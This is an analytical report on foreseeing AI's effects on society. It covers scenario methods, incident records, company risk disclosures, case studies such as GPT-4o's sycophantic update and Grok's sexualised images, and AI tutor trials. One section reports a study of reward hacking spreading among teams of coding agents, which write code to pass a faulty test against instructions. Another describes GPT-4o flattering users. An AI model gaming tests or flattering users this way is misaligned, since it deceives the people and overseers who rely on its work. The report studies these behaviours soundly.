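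People who adapt the set can narrow it further. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed advanced AI and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. These scenarios are sensible for studying the pressure that advanced AI would put on hospitals, but they cannot be used to test whether a plan that relies on AI would still work if AI progress slowed.

### Two-by-two grids, Delphi and cross-impact analysis

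The simplest alternative is a two-by-two grid, which crosses two critical uncertainties to give four scenarios, as in the earlier example of AI companions. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) crosses the pace of AI progress with the readiness of the workforce. In its most hopeful scenario, Supercharged Progress, AI advances exponentially and the skills to use it are widespread.

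A grid is easy to explain and remember, and needs no voting or computer. It has only two axes, so every other factor, including security and access to the best models, has to go into the background or follow from one of them. The axes have to be fairly independent, or one corner will make no sense. But planners using a grid cannot skip a corner, which is one advantage over the UK method. If the office had drawn a grid of capability against adoption, it would have had to write about very capable AI that few people use.

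In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously. An organiser sends them a summary of the answers, and they may then revise their own. Anonymity prevents a famous or forceful member from swaying the group. Planners can use the results to choose critical uncertainties or to judge which pairs of values clash. But the method does not itself check whether the answers fit together into a possible world. It also tends to bring opinions closer together, while a scenario set needs unusual views as well. If one expert in twenty expects AI progress to stop in 2027, a Delphi summary may barely mention that view, even though it could be the basis for a scenario.

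In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how likely each event is and how much its occurrence would change the odds of the others. If they give very capable AI a 50 percent chance and think it would make wide adoption 80 percent likely, then capable AI without wide adoption has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent. A morphological analyst, who must either keep or remove each pair, might have removed this one, whereas cross-impact analysis keeps it with a weight of 10 percent.

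This method requires somebody to supply the probabilities, which people cannot agree on under deep uncertainty. The numbers must also be consistent. In the same example, capable AI and wide adoption occur together in 40 percent of cases, so an expert who puts the overall chance of wide adoption at 30 percent has made a mistake. The office's 2026 report applies only part of this method, with tables of how each factor might affect the others but no numbers. Some entries list opposite effects. For instance, very capable AI could start an arms race or frighten countries into cooperating.

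### Two other sets

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five main scenarios with two endings each. The think tank also used morphological analysis, but with more specific factors. It began with 25 and kept nine that seemed relevant to big decisions and reasonably independent of one another. Each factor is a statement that is either true or false, such as that AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, so the nine factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

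The centre explains which combinations it removed and why, so others can dispute its choices. It ruled out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI had greatly accelerated AI research, because it thought governments would not otherwise treat the technology as a national security priority. According to the UK office's evidence, many already do. The centre also dropped futures in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse. It accepted that these were plausible but considered misuse more relevant to policy. This exclusion is normative in Ritchey's sense, and the centre was open about its reason.

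Another exclusion probably removed more than the centre intended. The centre checked groups of three factors as well as pairs, since three values can clash even when any two are compatible. It reasoned that, without an international agreement on AI, no developer could be a full year ahead of everyone else while the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. This is true if the front-runner is American, but if a Chinese company is a year ahead, the American developer is behind it and both conditions are met. The exclusion covers 64 of the 512 combinations, including every future in which China takes a clear lead without an agreement.

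Twenty experts commented on drafts and corrected another blind spot. The centre had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but reviewers argued that the rivals might settle into a long and wary standoff. The published scenario includes both endings. The centre calls its approach inspired by Delphi, though the experts also debated online, without the anonymity of the original method.

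The nine factors include neither job losses nor public backlash. The centre dropped job losses because it considered them a result of other factors, mainly how autonomous AI becomes. It dropped backlash because it considered this a cause that acts through other factors, such as the chance of a treaty. Leaving both out avoids counting the same thing twice, but it ties employment to technology. Unlike the UK set, the centre's factors cannot describe two futures with equally capable AI but different labour markets.

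In the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues deliberately keep an even narrower scope, describing only what AI can do in 2030. Their four scenarios have progress stalling, slowing, continuing or accelerating. They score nine abilities in each, including language, creativity and the control of robots, and add eight variants, such as an AI that is excellent at digital work but poor at physical tasks. They assign no probabilities. The nine experts they interviewed mostly expected something between slow and continued progress, but all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

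The OECD team left society out of its scenarios, which made them easier to compare with events. In the scenario where progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours, roughly what it could do when the team stopped collecting evidence in October 2025. METR's results from November 2026 already exceed that level for software, with tasks that take people about a working week. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario assumed.

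The three sets of scenarios agree on many points, including that AI could either level off or surpass human experts within a few years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because the sets share contributors. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also advised the centre and the UK office, as did another researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The UK's Take-Off and the OECD's fastest scenario describe the robots of 2030 in the same words.

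## Which harms have developers failed to foresee?

Researchers can check whether a set of scenarios leaves out important harms by comparing it with harms that have already happened. Several teams have used AI incident records to find which harms developers warn about and which they leave out.

### What developers write in their warnings

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) draws on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Developers can attach a model card, a short document that describes the model and its limits. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 model cards. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections were blank templates. That left 9,668 cards, about 2 percent of the total, with substantive information about risk, and developers had copied much of it from one another.

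After removing copies, the team had 2,672 cards with original text. They used a language model to extract the risks and sort them into seven categories, then checked samples by hand. After merging duplicates, they had 2,863 distinct risks. They compared these developers' warnings with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 published frameworks, mostly by researchers. They also compared them with the AI Incident Database, where volunteers edit reports of harm that has occurred. The database held 869 incidents in January 2025.

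| Kind of harm | Developers' warnings (%) | Researchers' lists (%) | Recorded incidents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failure | 81 | about 40 | 51 |
| Malicious use | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Privacy and security | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Jobs, inequality and the environment | under 2 | 18 | 4 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1 | 7 | 2 |

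(The researchers' figure in the top row is what remains after subtracting the other rows.)

Developers mostly write about problems they can see when they test a model, such as biased training data, wrong labels or texts too long for it to process. These problems account for about half of the recorded incidents. Researchers write much more about effects on society. Developers rarely mention people who use a model to harm others, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15 percent of incidents. One developer of a text-to-video model listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk. Fraudsters need realistic faces, but the warning is too vague to help anybody prevent fraud.

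Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use and misinformation. For malicious use, the evidence is strong for developers but fairly weak for researchers. Malicious use makes up only five percentage points less of the researchers' risks than of the recorded incidents, and some of that gap could arise because people labelled the risks while a language model labelled the incidents. When the team ran the same model on the researchers' risks, it labelled 32 of them, about 3 percent of the list, as malicious use when people had put them in other categories. For misinformation, developers are closer to the incident record than researchers are.

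The catalogue is good evidence of which risks people who share models write down, but much weaker evidence of which risks they foresee. For the comparison, the team counted all 37,401 warnings, including copies, because the same risk can also appear in several papers and the same harm in several news reports. But a developer who copies another's model card may not have thought about the risks at all. Another developer may have thought of fraud and decided not to publicise it. The largest AI companies also publish their main risk assessments elsewhere.

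### What companies tell investors

Companies have more reason to be careful when they write to investors. Those registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe in their filings any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and investors can sue if the description is misleading. In *Whose Risks Count?*, published in November, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these filings to check whether companies had warned of the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused.

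The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, the company that supplied or used the AI system had filings from both before and after the event. The researchers used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and checked samples by hand.

In half of the incidents (950), the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 845 it disclosed the risk both times, in 99 only afterwards, and in seven only beforehand. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, which include errors, false output and security holes, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. But the overall share of incidents with no disclosure fell from 68 percent in 2022 to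 26 percent in the first half of 2026.

The missing half probably includes harms that companies foresaw. Disinformation and surveillance account for 64 of the incidents, and in 62 of them the company disclosed no such risk. Alphabet and Meta, which appear often in the data, have faced public criticism over disinformation for a decade. A likelier explanation than lack of foresight is that these harms rarely cost the company anything, since they fall on the public and give no particular person a strong claim for compensation. Allmendinger and colleagues lean towards this explanation, but they observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them.

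A disclosure also doesn't prove that the company foreseen the specific harm. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI, which a lawyer could write without imagining any particular accident. Companies also seldom changed their warnings after an incident. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led to new wording that referred to the technology, product or harm involved.

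### Misuse and poor deployment

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analyses reports of 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. For each incident, two researchers recorded who was harmed, how, and which failures contributed. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, about 40 percent. Hallucination, where a system presents false information as fact, contributed to 56. In most incidents, the victims had not been using the system.

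Li and colleagues also discuss an earlier study of 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI, which found nearly the opposite. Most of the harm was not malicious, and it usually fell on the person using the system. Planners who relied on those older incidents would have been poorly prepared for generative AI. Learning from incidents generally has this weakness, because a new technology can change who gets hurt and how.

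Li and colleagues also had a category for uses that the developer failed to anticipate, and put only six incidents in it. The low count doesn't show that developers have good foresight, because the researchers worked from public reports, which seldom reveal what a developer expected. They also coded malicious use separately, whether or not the developer had foreseen it.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents that involved children. Most came from an OECD news monitor, which Li and colleagues had left out because it gathers reports automatically. Jiao and colleagues assigned each incident one main failure. The main failure was how people or organisations deployed the system in 779 cases, misuse in 297, technical failure of the model in 196 (15 percent), and the handling of private data in 59. The researchers agreed only moderately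 when they coded these failures separately, so the figures are approximate, but the gap between deployment and technical failure is so large that it would remain even if many incidents were miscoded.

In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Detectors often make such errors, but this one did harm because nobody checked the alert before the police acted on it. In another case, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, an AI companion service. Jiao and colleagues point out that every message in such a relationship can pass a safety check while the relationship as a whole does harm. A developer who tests one reply at a time would miss this danger.

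### What incident data cannot show

Incident databases depend heavily on the press. Journalists write about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI) because readers understand them and find them alarming. They hear much less about faults that a company finds in its own tests and keeps quiet, or about students and employees who use AI against the rules. Allmendinger and colleagues add that the databases give too much weight to large companies in English-speaking countries.

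Incident databases often miss slow harms, such as growing dependence on AI companions, partly because of how they define an incident. The two databases that Li and colleagues used count single events, and one requires the event to be sudden. Jiao and colleagues counted 316 incidents in which the main harm to a child was sexualisation and 79 in which it was addiction or compulsive use, but they warn that this ranking reflects which incidents become public.

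Harms to jobs, inequality and the environment make up 18 percent of the risks researchers identify but 4 percent of recorded incidents. Rao and colleagues regard the researchers as forward-looking, since such harms take longer to appear. They may well be right, but the incident record cannot confirm it, because the same gap would appear if researchers had exaggerated these risks.

The databases also record harms but not how often AI is used. If recorded incidents double in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may be using it, or reporters may be paying more attention.

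Shares of incidents can be especially misleading about catastrophes. Suppose one incident in 10,000 harms a million people and each of the others harms one person. The rare kind then makes up 0.01 percent of incidents but accounts for 99 percent of victims. A catastrophe that has never happened has a share of zero, however likely it is next year. The largest collection of incidents goes back to 2016. If the risk of an AI catastrophe had been 20 percent in each of ten years, there would still have been about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting through all ten without one. Few people think the risk was ever that high, but ten years without a catastrophe do little to rule it out. They are even weaker evidence about future systems, which may be able to do things that no system could do in those years.

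Finally, if a developer foresees a harm and prevents it, no incident enters the database, so a study that starts from incidents will underestimate how often developers foresee harms. Individual cases can fill part of this gap, because they come with a record of who warned of what, and when.

### A known risk that OpenAI did not test for

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, put the number of people using ChatGPT every week at some 500 million. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

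During this kind of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement when the company tested it alone.

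The update then did well in tests before launch. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users and judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had pushed the model towards flattery. The automated tests of its behaviour also gave good results, but none measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI paid less attention to how the model might affect everyone else. This oversight was almost the reverse of the one in the model cards.

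This was only partly a failure of foresight. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not part of the launch checks. Some expert testers also reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good ratings from trial users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

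OpenAI seems to have been surprised by how changes that were harmless alone would combine, and by how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen much less of this use a year earlier and had not made it a main concern. Sycophancy matters far more when people seek advice on decisions such as whether to leave a marriage than when they want help with a spreadsheet.

### A harm that came as predicted

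In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted the deepfake videos it could find online and reported that 96 percent were pornography made without the subject's consent. Vice noted that every pornographic video in the study targeted women. The report also covered an app that "undressed" women in photographs. Its creators had taken it offline, but copies were still circulating, and according to Fortune (2019), Deeptrace expected the software to keep spreading and changing.

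Jiao and colleagues describe a case from 2023 in which students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to make nude images of their classmates. By 2026, people had downloaded such apps more than 705 million times, according to Euronews (2026).

The warnings became much more specific in August 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI gave its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, a "Spicy" setting that produced nudity. Users could not apply the setting to real photographs they uploaded. In *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), the Consumer Federation of America and 14 other organisations told US authorities that xAI could remove this limit at any moment, and that doing so would "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, made its prediction in the headline *Grok's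 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*.

The torrent came less than five months later, in a slightly different way. In late December, users of the social network X, which xAI owns, began asking Grok's public account to edit real photographs of women and children to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days.

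There are two estimates of how many were sexual. The New York Times used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 and estimated just over three million, including images of men and children, using a broad definition that included swimwear. Its estimate of more than 23,000 images of children is based on 101 in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. Neither method measured consent. But even the lower overall estimate is far larger than earlier collections, such as one of the largest deepfake forums, which had 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023.

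X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January and later stopped Grok's public account from showing real people in revealing clothing. Neither limit covered Grok's own app or website. Months later, Henry Ajder, who had worked on the Deeptrace report in 2019, said Grok's safeguards were still below the standard of other mainstream tools (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*).

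After the outrage over Grok, European Union lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to ban nudification apps (Brussels Signal, *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules*, 2026). The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It prohibits AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, as well as those that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Apps built for other purposes can also fall under the ban, because it covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). This could include a general image generator like Grok's.

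The ban came seven years after Deeptrace's warning and less than a year after the scandal. Preventing this harm did not require better foresight, because xAI had a detailed public warning about its own product and its competitors had already shown that stricter safeguards were possible.

### The disinformation that people expected

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first withheld the full version out of concern that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It then released larger versions in stages while watching for misuse. When it published the full model that November, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far.

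Deepfakes raised similar fears. Deeptrace's founder, Giorgio Patrini, wrote in *Mapping the deepfake landscape* that deepfakes put the integrity of democracies around the world at risk, and Fortune reported that many experts expected people to use them to try to sway the 2020 US presidential election. By 2024, when the United States, India, Britain and many other countries held elections, image and voice generators had become cheap and convincing, and many people predicted large numbers of fakes.

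Some AI disinformation did appear in the 2024 elections, but studies did not find a flood of it. In January, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the deepfakes they examined for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). These included ordinary campaign material and AI presenters that journalists in Venezuela used to avoid arrest. The Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the American election.

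These findings are limited because researchers can count the fakes that people notice but not those that circulate in private messages, and because it is very difficult to measure how a fake affects a vote. A slow loss of trust in genuine recordings would not show up in these counts.

Kapoor and Narayanan found that most of the deceptive fakes they examined would have been easy to make without AI, by editing a video or giving an old photograph a false caption. If the supply of misinformation was never the main constraint, making it easier to produce would not change much. Their explanation fits the evidence better than the possibility that the warnings worked. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused about 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the election, but anyone it refused could have used a less restrictive tool. Prevention explains even less in the case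 of GPT-2, because the full model was available to everyone within nine months.

Fake videos remain a danger in elections. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed one candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She still won easily. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that short conversations with chatbots shifted the political views of British adults, and that techniques that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Such persuasion could matter more than fake videos, but few of the predictions for 2024 were about it.

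In several of the incidents that Li and colleagues reviewed, impostors also used deepfakes of senior executives to defraud their companies. People who worried about synthetic media in 2019 were right that others would abuse it, but many of them focused on elections, while most of the damage was falling on women and, later, on victims of fraud.

### Foresight or action?

Only the disinformation cases were mainly errors of foresight, and the error was expecting too much harm too soon. Grok's images resulted from a failure to act. OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o was partly a failure of foresight but more a failure to act, because the company knew about sycophancy, had no launch test for it and overruled the testers who sensed a problem.

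Four well-known cases don't show how often developers fail in each way. Hindsight also makes failures to act on warnings look more common than they are. One repository lists 967 risks, and somebody has warned of almost anything that could go wrong, so it is easy to find an earlier warning after an accident. A company cannot act on every warning. The one about Grok deserved more weight than most because it named the product, the safeguard that prevented the harm and the result of removing it. OpenAI's testers could say only that something felt wrong, which is much harder to weigh against data showing that users were satisfied.

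## Why is the effect of an AI system on society so hard to foresee?

Developers ignored some warnings, but many effects of AI surprise even people who look for them. In a 1936 paper on unanticipated consequences, the sociologist Robert Merton named five causes of such surprises. A school district that buys a chatbot tutor to explain schoolwork and set exercises could run into all five.

The most obvious cause is ignorance. The district doesn't know how pupils will use the tutor at home, and finding out would take time and money, so even sensible officials eventually decide without knowing. Officials can also be wrong, for example if they assume that a tutor that worked in one keen school will work in forty. Merton called another cause the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people want the intended result so much that they don't consider any others. A district under pressure to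 raise this year's maths scores may never ask whether pupils are losing patience with hard problems. Basic values can have the same effect. An official who believes that every child has a right to the newest technology may think side effects are irrelevant. Finally, a prediction can change the behaviour it describes. If the district announces that pupils will use the tutor to cheat on homework, teachers may prevent the cheating by moving graded work into the classroom.

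People can use Merton's list to sort failures afterwards, but not to identify which mistake they are making now. The causes also overlap. *Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) treats values as part of interest. An official who missed a side effect could also have been ignorant, mistaken and too eager all at once.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that timing adds to the problem. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote the full passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

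A technology becomes hard to control because people arrange other things around it. A school that relies on an AI tutor may hire fewer teaching assistants and train its staff on one company's software, and that company will then lobby to keep the contract. Forecasts can make this worse. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy policy, in which planners expected demand to grow and built extra capacity to avoid shortages. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and demand grew as the planners had expected. AI companies could create a similar circle if they built data centres for the demand they expected and then cut prices to fill them.

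The dilemma is real but weaker than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews forty years in which industrial democracies managed many technological risks well. According to the article, new technologies often do harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting a known pollutant, and regulators can then estimate the harm without fully understanding the technology. Nobody can calculate every way a nuclear power station or an airliner might fail, but operators still add several layers of protection.

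The article groups AI with nanotechnology and synthetic biology, as technologies whose effects are harder to foresee. Each covers many different activities, and the risks depend heavily on what people choose to do. This suggests asking how each harm from AI would come about, rather than whether AI as a whole is predictable. Engineers can estimate how much electricity a planned data centre will use, but they have no comparable way to estimate how AI companions will affect teenagers' friendships.

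Software is also sometimes easier to correct after release than a physical product such as a car. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. But developers can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and switching off an AI tutor doesn't bring back the teaching assistants it replaced.

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. He favoured choices that people could reverse cheaply, such as many small installations over a few huge ones, even if they were less efficient. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out: keeping regulation flexible enough to follow the evidence, or trying to predict early which futures a technology might lead to. Flexible regulation only works if regulators have time to respond to the harm. *Lessons from complexity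 theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated trading tool, where regulators who waited for complete information might intervene too late to help.

### Similar tutors, opposite results

A product's effects also depend on who uses it and how. Three randomised trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, had very different results. Researchers chose at random who got the tutor, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the tutor.

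Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of Google's own Gemini tutor with 1,763 junior secondary pupils in Sierra Leone. Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026) adds that the pupils were in 12 schools in one district. The researchers asked teachers in 24 classrooms to use the tutor in half of their weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, and used another 24 classrooms as the comparison. Access to the tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. The p-value of 0.029 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be very small or very large.

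*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises. Pupils made small gains whether or not their version of the site had an AI tutor, and those who had the tutor seldom used it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course at a US university, across 30 instructors. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

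The results of all four trials fit the idea that AI tutors help when teachers run the lesson and do harm when students are left to themselves. In the fourth, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and learning improved among 7,200 students, although their engagement and satisfaction did not change. But the trials also differed in the software, the students' ages and the measure of success, such as a maths test or a final grade. Nobody gave the same tutor to all of these groups, so the trials cannot show how much of the difference comes from the setting.

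The effect of an AI system can be difficult to measure even afterwards. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial in English secondary-school science in which pupils with an AI tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. However, 31 percent of the pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group, which could have biased the result in either direction.

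A forecaster who knew everything about AI tutoring software in 2025 still could not have given one useful figure for its effect on learning. A school district would learn more from a pilot in its own schools than from a trial elsewhere, but an eight-week pilot is too short to show how children learn after ten years with an AI tutor.

### What happens when AI systems work together

Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, but companies increasingly run teams of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such teams.

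Vaid gave agents programming problems with one incorrect test that correct code always failed. Vaid told them not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not do the task properly. Honest agents therefore failed the test or reported it. Those that cheated typically wrote code to return the wrong answer needed to pass. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four fifths of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

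Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. A rare behaviour can become common this way because one agent is enough to start it. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7 percent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69 percent.

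Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it there then cheated. Warnings worked much better if they came early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82 percent when the check had already accepted it.

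Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and those without one cheated 2 percent of the time. Within three rounds, cheating reached 30 percent where the honest agents stayed silent and 12 percent where they posted warnings.

It is uncertain how far this applies elsewhere. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The result also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The cheating didn't always last, either. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, but in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed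 the rule on the second problem.

Some of the cheating in teams came from a sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in a team with an empty record and without that sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated. In many of the experiments, Vaid showed agents a record prepared in advance, so developers could test for this effect without the expense of running hundreds of agents together, but only if they thought to look for it.

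The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that cheating has also spread among agents outside Vaid's experiments. The cause is harder to identify there. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that, in one case, the agents that found a shared message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

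### Abilities that appear suddenly

A single model's abilities can surprise its developers even when training goes exactly as planned. During training, developers track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) pointed out that the loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow, but that particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with up to 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, solved fewer than 1 percent of three-digit addition problems. The 13-billion-parameter version solved 8 percent, and the 175-billion-parameter version solved 80 percent.

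Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps in models' abilities come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, success on the whole task goes from 0.1 percent to 3 percent to 35 percent. Researchers who scored each step would have seen the improvement before success on the whole task rose sharply.

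That explains much of the surprise, but the surprise can still do harm because people use whole answers, and a program with one wrong line may not run at all. Developers can also extrapolate only the abilities that somebody has thought to measure. Measures have improved since 2022, and METR's task lengths now follow a fairly regular trend, but Cotra's forecasts of them soon looked too low. Models may also behave differently when their input looks like a test, so good test results can be misleading.

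Even perfect forecasts of what AI systems can do would not be enough to predict their effect on society. A developer who knew exactly which maths problems an AI tutor could solve would still not know whether pupils in Tennessee would use it.

### Little reason to look ahead

Foreseeing an AI system's effects on society takes work that few people who build AI have much reason to do. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related fields. All 20 considered it important to think about the unintended consequences of their research, and 18 had already experienced some. But none looked for them proactively, and four said they spent no time thinking about them.

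Most researchers waited until something happened before considering how their work might affect society. One changed research topic after reading Reddit comments about a project video. Another released a demo expecting little interest, and the public tested it with more than a million inputs designed to make it fail.

Many researchers assumed that somebody else was checking. Some relied on their university's ethics board, but these boards protect people who take part in studies, and US rules don't allow them to review a project's effects on society. Students trusted their supervisors to spot problems, while several professors believed ethics courses now prepared students well. Other researchers felt work meant to do good was unlikely to do much harm, which is close to what Merton meant by the immediacy of interest.

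Do and colleagues chose the 20 interviewees for variety, so we can't use the counts to estimate how common these attitudes are. The interviews also don't show that researchers would have foreseen more harms if they had tried harder. One language researcher said it was "extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong" without seeing a product in use. But researchers who never try to predict harms can't find out which ones they could have predicted.

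In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tried to get researchers to foresee the effects of their work by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both good and bad. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined a sample of the statements and found that they varied in how specific they were, how certain they sounded and whether they described benefits or harms. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from the whole conference and concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance. By then NeurIPS had replaced the statements with a checklist.

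Several of the scientists Do and colleagues interviewed thought such statements were superficial. One said that most reviewers would not seriously consider them when deciding whether to accept a paper. Authors also tend to write them last, when the design is already fixed. Neither study of the NeurIPS statements checked whether the predicted effects later occurred, so it is unclear whether authors who wrote more foresaw more.

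Companies can afford specialists, but they face similar pressures. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in firms organised around product launches and numerical targets, and frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues they depended on. Raising problems often put their careers at some risk.

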